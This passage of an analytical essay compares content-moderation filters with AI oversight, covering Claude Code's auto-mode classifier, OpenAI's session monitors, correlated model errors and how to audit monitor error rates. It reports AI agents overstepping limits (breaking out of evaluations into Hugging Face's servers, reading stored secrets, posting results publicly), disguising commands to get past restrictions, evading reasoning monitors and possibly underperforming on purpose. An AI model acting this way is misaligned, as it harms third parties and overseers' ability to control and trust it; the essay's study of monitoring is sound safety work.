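Published testing did not keep pace with this step. When Anthropic announced the October change, it noted that its published data were specifically for Claude Code. It said it had used the findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, and the Chrome guide mentions tests by outside security experts. But neither the announcement nor the guide gives an error rate for emails, calendar changes or web forms. On the public evidence, the extension fits the definition of mission creep used for content filters, though Anthropic announced it openly.

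The results for code may not carry over to other work, such as sending emails, which can't be reliably taken back the way a file can often be restored to an earlier version. A message that reveals too much to the wrong colleague is also harder to recognise than a command that deletes a database, because the harm depends on who the people are and what they already know. At two of the three companies that Vorwerck profiled in August, some staff kept such actions out of auto mode. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switched to manual approval when Claude reviewed colleagues' code on his behalf, and a manager at Garner Health had configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

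In Cowork, Claude must ask before permanently deleting files, and users can require it to ask each time it uses a particular tool, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. The same page warns that the automated check can miss risky actions. The check also skips any tool the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector, the link to the outside service, marks the tool as destructive. This gap resembles the unchecked file edits in Claude Code. Someone who chose that setting for an email tool to avoid repeated prompts may therefore have neither a person nor a classifier checking what Claude sends.

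## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI checks the coding agents that its own staff use with a monitor that reads the record of a whole session. The record includes the agent's chain of thought, which is the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, judges each action before it runs, without seeing the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's monitor can detect a pattern that no single command would reveal, and agents often state plainly in their chain of thought what they are trying to do. But in the system that OpenAI described in March 2026, staff learned of a problem only after the agent had acted.

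### The March 2026 system

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It received everything the agent had read, written and done, graded the severity of anything suspicious, and passed the more serious cases to staff for review within 30 minutes. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups.

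In five months the monitor processed tens of millions of records. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. It caught agents disguising commands or calling other copies of themselves to get past a restriction, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed this behavior to overeagerness to finish the user's task. The company had found no real case of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

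A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, so staff could examine each one properly, unlike hurried content moderators. But we can't calculate from the total how often an alert was right. Suppose tests caused 600 of the alerts. The agents would have misbehaved 200 times if reviewers confirmed half of the other 400, but only 40 times if they confirmed a tenth. OpenAI does not appear to have published the share of its alerts that were correct, in March or since.

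### What the absence of top-level alerts means

The lack of alerts at the highest level could mean that the agents never did anything that bad, or that the monitor failed to see it. If *k* records contain such behaviour and the monitor detects each case independently with probability *r*, the chance of no alert at all is

(1 − *r*)^*k*

With ten cases and a detection rate of 90%, the chance of no alerts is one in ten billion, so the absence of alerts would practically rule out ten cases. With a detection rate of 5%, the chance is 60%, and the absence of alerts would be very weak evidence. Nobody knows the detection rate for scheming, since OpenAI has no confirmed real examples to test the monitor on. Staff can write artificial examples, but testing on these measures detection only of the kinds of scheming that staff thought of.

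OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees independently reported, plus cases that no employee had reported. This is a useful check, but like Anthropic's test on 52 overreaching actions, it covers only cases that people noticed. For example, if there were 20 obvious incidents, such as a deleted folder, and 80 subtle ones, employees might report only ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that caught all 20 obvious incidents and eight subtle ones would have flagged everything employees reported but missed 72 of the 100 incidents.

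The highest level is also narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with a newer model, describes a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan, though an agent can do a great deal of damage without one. According to the card, only false positives and artificial tests had ever triggered level 4, so its precision on real work was zero. That is unsurprising when such misbehaviour is so rare, and it is no reason to abolish the level.

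### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

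OpenAI says the agents acted as they did because they were trying to complete the evaluations. That may explain why the September card could still say that no real case had ever triggered level 4. Another possible explanation is that the monitor did not read these records. The 99.9% in March was a share of internal coding traffic, and evaluations are a different use of the models. Such a figure can be accurate even if the total excludes the riskiest work. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs, but only later extended monitoring to all evaluations and training runs of its newest models.

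An internal team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same board, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. An audit of the tool would count that alert as a success. Meta similarly received an automatic alert about the Colombian police cartoon but had still not reviewed the image a month later. A monitor's miss rate therefore has to be considered alongside how staff respond to its alerts.

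On 20 July 2026 OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, about an internal model built to work alone for long periods. Employees who used it had seen failures that OpenAI's earlier tests missed. For instance, the model was told to post a result only on Slack, but it got past its restrictions and also posted the result on a public website. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When staff replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

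OpenAI gives no rates for this test, so readers have to rely on its grading. One miss was a command to kill every process the agent was allowed to kill on its machine, which had no effect because it timed out. The low grade may be fair, but it was partly luck that the command failed.

The same article reported no serious circumvention of safeguards since access had resumed several weeks earlier. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July, the day after the article appeared. The article's statement may well have been accurate, because it concerned employees' use of one model and the intrusion came from evaluations. But an outsider can learn little from "we have not observed" without knowing where the company was looking.

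### Wider monitoring and fewer flags

After the intrusion, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve security and expand monitoring. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also promised to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, the same limit it had given in March for reviewing serious cases. By September, its monitoring covered all internal use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and the system could page people who could stop the work.

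OpenAI also extended similar monitoring to customers. The customer monitor runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Coverage is less complete than inside the company. For some requests from customers' own software, the system can't connect the steps into one record or pause the work automatically.

Before the release, OpenAI used the monitor to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had both models redo it with simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts at level 3 or above and 73 of Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

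It is less clear that Astra misbehaved less than half as often as Sol. The monitor based its judgement on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was generally shorter and less revealing. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, and every flag was correct, the true totals would be about 91 for Sol and 85 for Astra. These detection rates are invented, but the fall in flags can measure a fall in misbehaviour only if the real rates are similar for the two models.

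Other results do suggest that Astra behaved better. In one test, OpenAI looked at what the agent did just after a second model refused to approve an action. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Such attempts are visible in the agent's actions, so this result depends much less on what the agent writes in its reasoning. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. But when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

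Sol's 73 flags are one in about 740 tasks, at least 27 times the rate of moderate alerts in March. This difference does not show that agents had become worse, because OpenAI had increased the number of categories of misbehaviour it tracks from six to 11, and the two severity scales may not match. The difference is a good reason not to treat either number as a rate of misbehaviour.

In some tests, mostly ones where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions generally did much better, though OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed on purpose. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra does this on safety tasks. His worry is not a measurement, but monitoring can't rule out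 the behaviour if it can't detect it.

Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, so OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning during training. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, the monitor it described in March. It found no clear loss of useful information but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

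### Why OpenAI uses its strongest models

After the March announcement, one reader asked whether a model that had begun to scheme would report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher agreed that such collusion was a concern, but thought that relying mainly on the most powerful models for monitoring was best on balance. The misbehaviour OpenAI had seen mostly involved agents focusing too heavily on completing the task, which gives a monitor no obvious reason to protect them. OpenAI also checks every record several times with different monitors, including older models.

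A stronger monitor is more likely to understand what a strong agent is doing, so using one is a sensible way to guard against overeagerness. The argument for using one to guard against scheming is partly circular, because OpenAI's evidence that its agents don't scheme comes largely from these monitors, which would be least trustworthy if the agents did. Using older models as monitors avoids some of that problem, since whatever went wrong in training a new model may not have affected its predecessors.

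### How often models make the same mistakes

Even a monitor that reports everything it detects can miss the same problems as the agent if both have learned the same error. Two monitors that each miss 20% of incidents would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent. If the second misses 70% of the incidents the first misses, they together miss 14%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and calculated how often both picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

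Being from the same company raised two models' agreement by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A monitor bought from a competitor would therefore probably be less independent of OpenAI's agents than one might expect. Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others and found that the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

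*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even larger overlap. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A developer with several monitors should therefore be wary of letting them vote. Sending a record to staff whenever any one monitor flags it would keep a correct flag from being outvoted, but it would also cause more false alarms.

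Exam questions differ from agents' records, and an agent that steals a password has not necessarily got a fact wrong. These figures are good evidence that language models' mistakes overlap, but they don't measure what share of one monitor's misses another would catch.

### Whether models favour their own work

A model may also judge its own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by keeping an action the same and changing where it appeared. In one version, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other, the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn, or the model rated it in the same reply that produced it.

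Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. When models rated whether code worked, a randomly chosen working solution got a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when the model rated its solution in the same reply. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

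Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when the code came from another model. Developers commonly test monitors on ready-made examples, so they could easily miss it.

This finding is fairly reassuring about OpenAI's arrangement, in which the monitor reads a finished record instead of continuing the agent's conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that moving the material into a new context largely avoids the bias. They also mention earlier research on self-preference, a separate tendency of models to favour their own outputs over others', which a new context would not necessarily remove. One group found that this tendency extends to models from the same family.

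Not every test finds favouritism. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the reasoning of three models, including GPT-4o itself, in a bargaining game. Measured against human judgements, GPT-4o did not favour its own reasoning over that of the other two. With only 54 samples per model, the check could have missed a modest bias.

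### Who outside OpenAI can check

The Syrian Archive could count the videos missing from YouTube because they had once been public. Records of OpenAI's internal agents are never public and contain confidential code, so outside researchers can examine the monitor only as far as OpenAI allows.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra for abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, such as control over its written reasoning. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and it could not complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored when working as an agent. Apollo Research had three days for its tests, with access to the model's reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI published both sets of limitations. Neither the institute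 nor Apollo measured the monitor's precision or miss rate on real internal work.

Outsiders got a closer look after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, the investigation involved the security firm CrowdStrike and included independent reports from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still did not disclose everything. An investigation of one known incident also can't show how many others the monitor missed.

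The law may not require developers to report such incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach. In the United States, a bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers report a model that hides its actions from monitoring, but only if this happens outside structured testing, so a company could argue that an escape during an evaluation is exempt.

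Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion because the agents had entered its systems. If they had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders would have had nothing to notice. State officials can demand documents that researchers can't, and in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, according to Axios.

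## Where the comparison between the two fields holds and where it fails

No independent body has published an error rate based on a random sample of real decisions for any of the seven cases, four from content filtering and three from AI oversight. The best available figures come from leaked documents, an archive, exam questions and the companies' own tests:

| Case | What is flagged | Best error figure | Who bears a false positive | How scope changed | What was disclosed | Remedy |
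|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Arabic moderation | Posts that seem to support listed groups | 77% of flags wrong, according to Facebook's staff; Meta disputes it | Arabic-speaking users | A ban on praise became a ban on glorification, support and unclear references | The rules, but not the full list or the classifiers' precision | Appeal; the Oversight Board for a few |
| GIFCT's database | Files that match a listed hash | None; about 2% of hashes have feedback | Users of every platform that acts on a wrong hash | From a UN list to attackers' footage, manifestos and glorification | Criteria and totals, but not the entries | A separate appeal on each platform |
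| War footage | Videos that look extremist or graphic | No error rate; the Syrian Archive found 21% of its saved videos offline | Witnesses, victims and investigators | Machine learning from 2017, less human review from 2020 | Removal totals | Appeal, or help from archivists and reporters |
| EU regulation | Posts judged to be terrorist content | None; the 92% figure measures compliance | Users with lawful posts | Referrals now far outnumber orders | Yearly reports with no breakdown by language | Complaint to the platform; court challenge to an order |
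| Fable 5's classifiers | Requests and answers on hacking, biology and other subjects | At least 38% of graduate science questions flagged at launch, from Vals AI's scores | Biologists, security researchers and other users | Rules loosened, but similar filters added to other models | Blocked subjects and a notice for each fallback | A weaker model's answer; trusted access |
| Claude Code's auto mode | An agent's actions | 0.4% false positives and 17% misses, measured by Anthropic | The user, who usually loses a little time | From optional coding feature to default in most Claude apps | Design, rules and test results | Retry, or the user overrides the block |
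| OpenAI's monitoring | Records of agents' work | None for real work | Staff who check alerts; users whose work stops | From staff's coding agents to customers | Alert totals and some tests | Staff review serious alerts |

### Rare targets

Terrorist posts and serious misbehaviour by AI agents each make up a tiny share of the activity being monitored. When OpenAI replayed past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged about one in 1,600 at severity 3 or above. If that were the true rate of serious misbehaviour, a monitor that caught every case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other tasks would still raise more false alarms than correct ones, the same problem the Home Office tool had.

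Minor misbehaviour is much more common. OpenAI's monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's attempts at severity 1 or 2, which cover lesser faults such as claiming success too early. Because these faults are not rare, even a mediocre monitor that looks for them could be right most of the time.

Developers such as OpenAI can also change the base rate by retraining their agents, whereas Meta can't retrain its users. In deliberately difficult tests with simulated workplace software, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 8.0% of cases and Astra in 3.0%. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of such outcomes and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Its precision would drop from 89% with Sol to 74% with Astra, because Astra causes fewer unwanted outcomes. Developers therefore have to measure precision again for each new model, and a fall may mean that the agent has improved.

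### Judgments that depend on context

A hash can't show why someone posted a propaganda video, just as the wording of a request to an AI model can't show who is asking. *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research* describes this problem from the perspective of a researcher in Nigeria, where the government had called for work on vaccines against Lassa fever. The author ran into safeguards while doing legitimate research and asks whether a model could work out that a user means well. A model usually can't tell from the text alone, because an attacker can write the same sentences.

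In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether a model's output is safe generally depends on how people use it, with some exceptions for content that is a problem in any setting. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes care. Content filtering supports both positions, because judging a gunman's own livestream takes little context, but judging whether an ambiguous video glorifies an attack takes a lot.

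Errors in both fields also concentrate where harmless and harmful items look alike. Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate comes from ordinary tool calls. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it checked in Ji and colleagues' test of ambiguous requests, which is about 80 times as high. Someone whose work is full of ambiguous requests will see a rate closer to the second figure.

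Filters can even be stricter with safe material than with risky material. Around Fable 5's launch, the personal website seconds0 tested the model with 120 harmless exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. With so few questions, that gap could be chance, and Anthropic has since loosened the biology classifier. But LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than test questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. LatchBio could not separate the classifiers' effect from that of other safeguards, so the pattern may come partly from the models themselves.

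One likely cause is that a filter learns the surface features of dangerous text. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested commercial filters for language models in early 2025. Most flagged any request written in the style of a known jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's safety training), even one for a hot chocolate recipe. They often missed dangerous questions asked plainly. General-purpose language models did better than the filters when the researchers simply asked them whether a prompt was harmful. This supports the use of language models as monitors in auto mode and at OpenAI, though the researchers could not test either company's system.

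### Pressure to avoid visible misses

Pan (2026), in *The Two-Sided Cost of AI Content Filters*, argues that filters become too strict because companies see misses more easily than false positives. Misses appear in screenshots, incident reports and regulators' questions, while false positives mostly go unnoticed because the affected users get frustrated and leave. Anthropic's stricter cybersecurity classifier in July fits this explanation well, since one publicised bypass had taken Fable 5 off the market.

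The comparison fails for Claude Code's auto mode, where Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false blocks because users who lose patience can switch the checks off. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also accepts that sellers of commercial filters may tolerate misses because false alarms cost them more. Which error an operator is under pressure to avoid therefore depends on whose complaints cost it money. A software company that pays for Claude Code can cancel, whereas YouTube loses almost nothing if a Syrian activist gives up.

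OpenAI has more balanced incentives when it monitors its own agents than platforms have when they filter terrorist content. False alarms waste its staff's time, and many of the problems it missed would damage its own systems. The incentives are no longer balanced when the damage falls on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face.

### Who writes the rules and reports the errors

Meta writes its terrorism rules, enforces them and publishes the statistics, and AI developers do the same with their monitors. Outsiders have had trouble checking the work of either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) introduces a test set that includes a platform's own moderation decisions, and reports that no earlier test set did. Researchers therefore had no standard way to compare a platform's decisions with those of other systems. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* left out Anthropic's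 constitutional classifiers because the public had no access to them.

AI companies have also published fewer rules than social media companies. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) compares Meta's roughly 80 pages of rules for its social networks with just over three pages for its AI. OpenAI's guidelines ran to little more than 1,000 words. Carozza and Nossel both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in this kind of oversight. The Board can overturn Meta's decisions to remove content, while neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to have an outside body that can overturn a monitor's decision.

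Auto mode differs from this pattern because its customers can change some of the rules. An organisation can tell the classifier which systems to trust, add actions to block and make exceptions, whereas Facebook users cannot edit Meta's list of banned groups. But an agent's emails or deletions may affect people outside the organisation, who have no say in the rules.

### Retries and bans

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to retry once, while a user whom Facebook wrongly bans for terrorism may lose years of posts and the means to appeal. Auto mode can therefore work acceptably with much lower precision than Meta needs, as long as the agent has a safe alternative. The harm a false positive does to Fable 5's users is somewhere in between, depending on how much they need the stronger model for their work.

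Retrying also gives dangerous actions another chance to succeed. OpenAI tested what agents do after they hit a barrier such as an access error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had left out controls that would probably have stopped many of the attempts.

### Free expression and users' interests

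Removing a post restricts a person's freedom of expression. An AI agent has no generally accepted right of that kind, so blocking its command to delete a folder wrongs nobody unless a person needed the folder deleted. Strict checks on agents are therefore easier to justify, but they can still cause the agents' users to lose time, money or information.

The distinction is less clear for chatbots. International human rights law protects the freedom to seek and receive information as well as to express opinions, so a biologist who gets a worse answer to a question has at least an arguable complaint. Carozza and Nossel point out that disputes on social media are about what users may post, while disputes about chatbots are about what the company's product tells the user. They still think the human rights standards the Board applies to posts suit chatbots equally well.

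US courts have not decided whether a model's answers count as speech. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's AI safety staff, describes a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide. A federal judge did not accept the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's answers. The case settled in early 2026, leaving the general question open.

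### Records that a developer can replay

A platform often can't establish who filmed a post or why, but a developer can record everything an agent read and did, run the task again and change one thing at a time. OpenAI did this when it replayed past coding tasks. To test how realistic the replays were, the company showed a model pairs of real and replayed records and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if the replays were indistinguishable from the real records.

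Developers can also plant misbehaviour, so they know exactly what monitors should find. OpenAI rebuilt some of its internal services in an isolated environment and told Astra to carry out a forbidden task alongside ordinary work. Software then checked whether the forbidden task had succeeded, and OpenAI compared the result with the monitors' verdicts. This gives a miss rate for planted cases without labelling records by hand. However, a model told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

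Good records help less in judging what the user wanted. A log can show that an agent deleted three branches after a request to "clean up", but not whether the user meant all three. Measurement is therefore much easier than in content moderation when it concerns what happened, but only somewhat easier when it concerns what the user permitted.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A platform that finds a missed propaganda video an hour later can still prevent some of the harm, because the harm grows as more people watch. But an AI agent can do all its damage at once. In one incident among Anthropic's own staff, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto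 mode blocked the actions in both incidents. If the report had been published, a review the next day could not have made it confidential again.

False positives in content filtering can cause permanent harm too, as when a platform deletes a video that was the only evidence of a war crime. When a monitor oversees an AI agent, the irreversible error is usually a missed harmful action, because a user can later approve a command that was wrongly blocked. Under the cost rule applied to Fable 5, this justifies a lower blocking threshold for actions that nobody can undo. Platforms can't as easily sort posts by whether deletion would do permanent harm, because they don't know which videos a prosecutor will later need.

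### Self-censorship and concealment

Some users avoid certain subjects or misspell words because they expect a filter to penalize them. Similarly, a model trained against its monitor may learn to leave out whatever the monitor looks for.

When content filters lead users to censor themselves, that is itself a harm because it suppresses lawful speech. But if a monitor deters an AI agent from stealing a password, the developer has achieved its aim, provided the agent also holds back when unmonitored. The danger is that the agent learns to hide the theft instead. This habit could also spread much faster than an evasion trick among users, because every copy of a model has the same training, whereas Arabic speakers who write without dots to evade filters have to learn the method from one another.

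OpenAI tests a related ability by telling models to control their written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause the increase by directly grading Astra's reasoning, and is still investigating. The result makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it doesn't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary work.

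A developer can respond by also checking actions. Anthropic notes that auto mode, which never reads the agent's reasoning, can still catch a model that conceals its motives if the action breaks a rule. Monitoring the reasoning can catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intent.

### The published debate

Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, made the comparison early. He acknowledged that people write most social media posts while software writes a chatbot's answers, and that content moderation was still "awful". One of his examples is the image generator Midjourney, which tried to prevent sexualised pictures by banning words such as "cervix". Instagram's block on #AlAqsa had the same fault, since both also blocked ordinary uses of the banned terms. He also asked whether AI companies should report how often they reject prompts and why.

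In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) argues that AI developers could avoid years of mistakes by learning from platforms' safety teams, though she notes that AI systems also "decide and act". She mentions GIFCT as an example of cooperation that came only after years of Islamic State content. The example supports her point about delay, but AI companies that copied GIFCT would also copy its lack of a published error rate.

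Forum AI is more sceptical. It argues that platforms came to rely on behavioural signals, such as how fast a post spreads, and that private conversations with a chatbot provide few of these. It also thinks that "should this stay up or come down?" was always the wrong question, and that developers should concentrate on training models to give good answers. This objection is strong for chatbots but weaker for agents. A system must allow or block each tool call, much as a platform must keep or remove each post, and the record of an agent's session contains many behavioural signals.

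Platforms must moderate users they did not create, whereas an AI developer that keeps finding the same misbehaviour can change the model or decide not to use it. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model to build safeguards, but he rejects monitoring as a lasting answer if models keep trying to get past their restrictions and keep getting better at it. OpenAI partly agrees, since it calls the model's alignment the main way to prevent harm and monitoring an additional layer.

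People also disagree about how much human judgment either field needs. In a talk that Iyer (2024) published in *Transcript*, Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, argued that people are "bad at content moderation" and that language models could improve it. In Anthropic's study, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports his view for routine approvals. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderators also work out what a community's rules should mean by discussing hard cases. If a model replaces those discussions, users may lose influence over the rules and ways to challenge a decision. That loss matters more for a filter on the public's questions than for a check on whether an agent may restart a server.

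### How close each form of AI oversight comes

Screening requests to Fable 5 is very similar to content filtering. In both, a company judges strangers' words under its own rules, often without the context it needs, and the people its mistakes harm most are a minority, so averages don't show how badly they are affected. Screening differs in that the fallback makes most errors less harmful than a deletion, and the risk of catastrophe can justify more errors. The company still needs to find out which groups those errors affect.

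The comparison partly holds for auto mode. Its classifier struggles with context much as content filters do, and its average error rates are a poor guide to how it handles ambiguous work. But the person affected by a wrongful block is usually present, can see what happened and can overrule it. Weak appeals are therefore a smaller worry than harmful actions the classifier misses, especially as auto mode expands to sending emails and other actions that people can't undo.

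OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is the least similar to content filtering, and has more in common with a bank's search for fraud among its employees. Like content filtering, it looks for rare targets, and outsiders rely on the company's own account of its errors. Its hardest problem is that the monitored system may learn to hide from the monitor, which only loosely resembles what social media users do. OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents is closer to content filtering, because a mistaken flag can stop the work of someone outside the company.

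## Safeguards for AI monitors: error audits, limits on scope, disclosure and appeal

AI developers can measure their monitors' errors much better than they have so far, and can borrow many other safeguards from content moderation. Human rights groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and expanded them in 2021. The principles call on companies to provide notice and appeals, and to publish the accuracy of their automated tools, including differences between languages. Many platforms endorsed the principles but did not meet them, so it matters how each safeguard would work and who would enforce it.

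### Auditing both kinds of error

An auditor needs two random samples, one of items the monitor flagged and one of items it let through. Reviewers then label every item without knowing whether the monitor flagged it. The flagged sample gives the monitor's precision, and the unflagged sample shows what it missed.

Suppose a monitor checks a million actions and flags 2,000. Reviewers label 500 of the flagged actions and find 100 harmful ones, so precision is 20% and about 400 of the 2,000 flags are right. They also label 10,000 of the 998,000 actions that the monitor let through and find one harmful action, which suggests about 100 misses overall. With about 400 harmful actions caught and 100 missed, the estimated miss rate is 20%. But this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single missed action. The 95% confidence interval runs from about three misses to about 550, which corresponds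 to a miss rate from under 1% to 58%.

The false positive rate is much easier to establish. In this example it is about 0.16%, and a company with complete logs knows without labelling anything that the rate can't be much higher than the share of items flagged. An outside tester, or a company testing a monitor before release, has to run known harmless cases through it and count the flags. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flags in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

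*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A tester therefore needs 3,000 harmless cases with no flags to show that the rate is below 0.1%. One false flag raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 4,700 cases.

A test needs enough cases from each group. If 3,000 cases are spread evenly over 30 languages, each language has only 100, and its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. Auditors should report results by language, profession and task, because filters have made unusually many mistakes with Arabic posts, biologists' questions and vague maintenance requests. They can't test every combination, because twenty languages, ten professions and ten tasks make 2,000 combinations, which would require six million cases at 3,000 each. Testing each language, profession and task separately would take 120,000 cases. At a minute each, reviewers would need 2,000 hours to confirm that these cases are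 harmless, or a little over a year's work for one person.

That is a small expense for a company like Anthropic or OpenAI. The bigger problem is privacy, since reviewers have to read the work of people nobody suspects of anything. Companies could limit the intrusion by asking users for permission or letting business customers label samples of their own data.

A more fundamental problem is that reviewers also make mistakes, and when harmful actions are rare, their mistakes can outnumber the monitor's. If reviewers wrongly label 0.5% of harmless actions as harmful, they will report about 50 misses in the sample of 10,000, which contains only one real miss. A second specialist should therefore independently check everything the first calls harmful, and the audit should report how often the two disagree. Reviewers should also record separately whether an item broke the rule and whether it was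 likely to do harm, because the rule itself can be flawed, as Meta's old rule on "shaheed" was.

### Published rates without an audit

The European Union's experience shows why companies' own figures are not enough. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish accuracy indicators, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight platforms. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but 52% recall, which means its tools missed nearly half of the violating content. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' content. Taken literally, that recall figure means its software found about one in every 670 violating items, though YouTube may have calculated recall differently from the other platforms.

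Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content.

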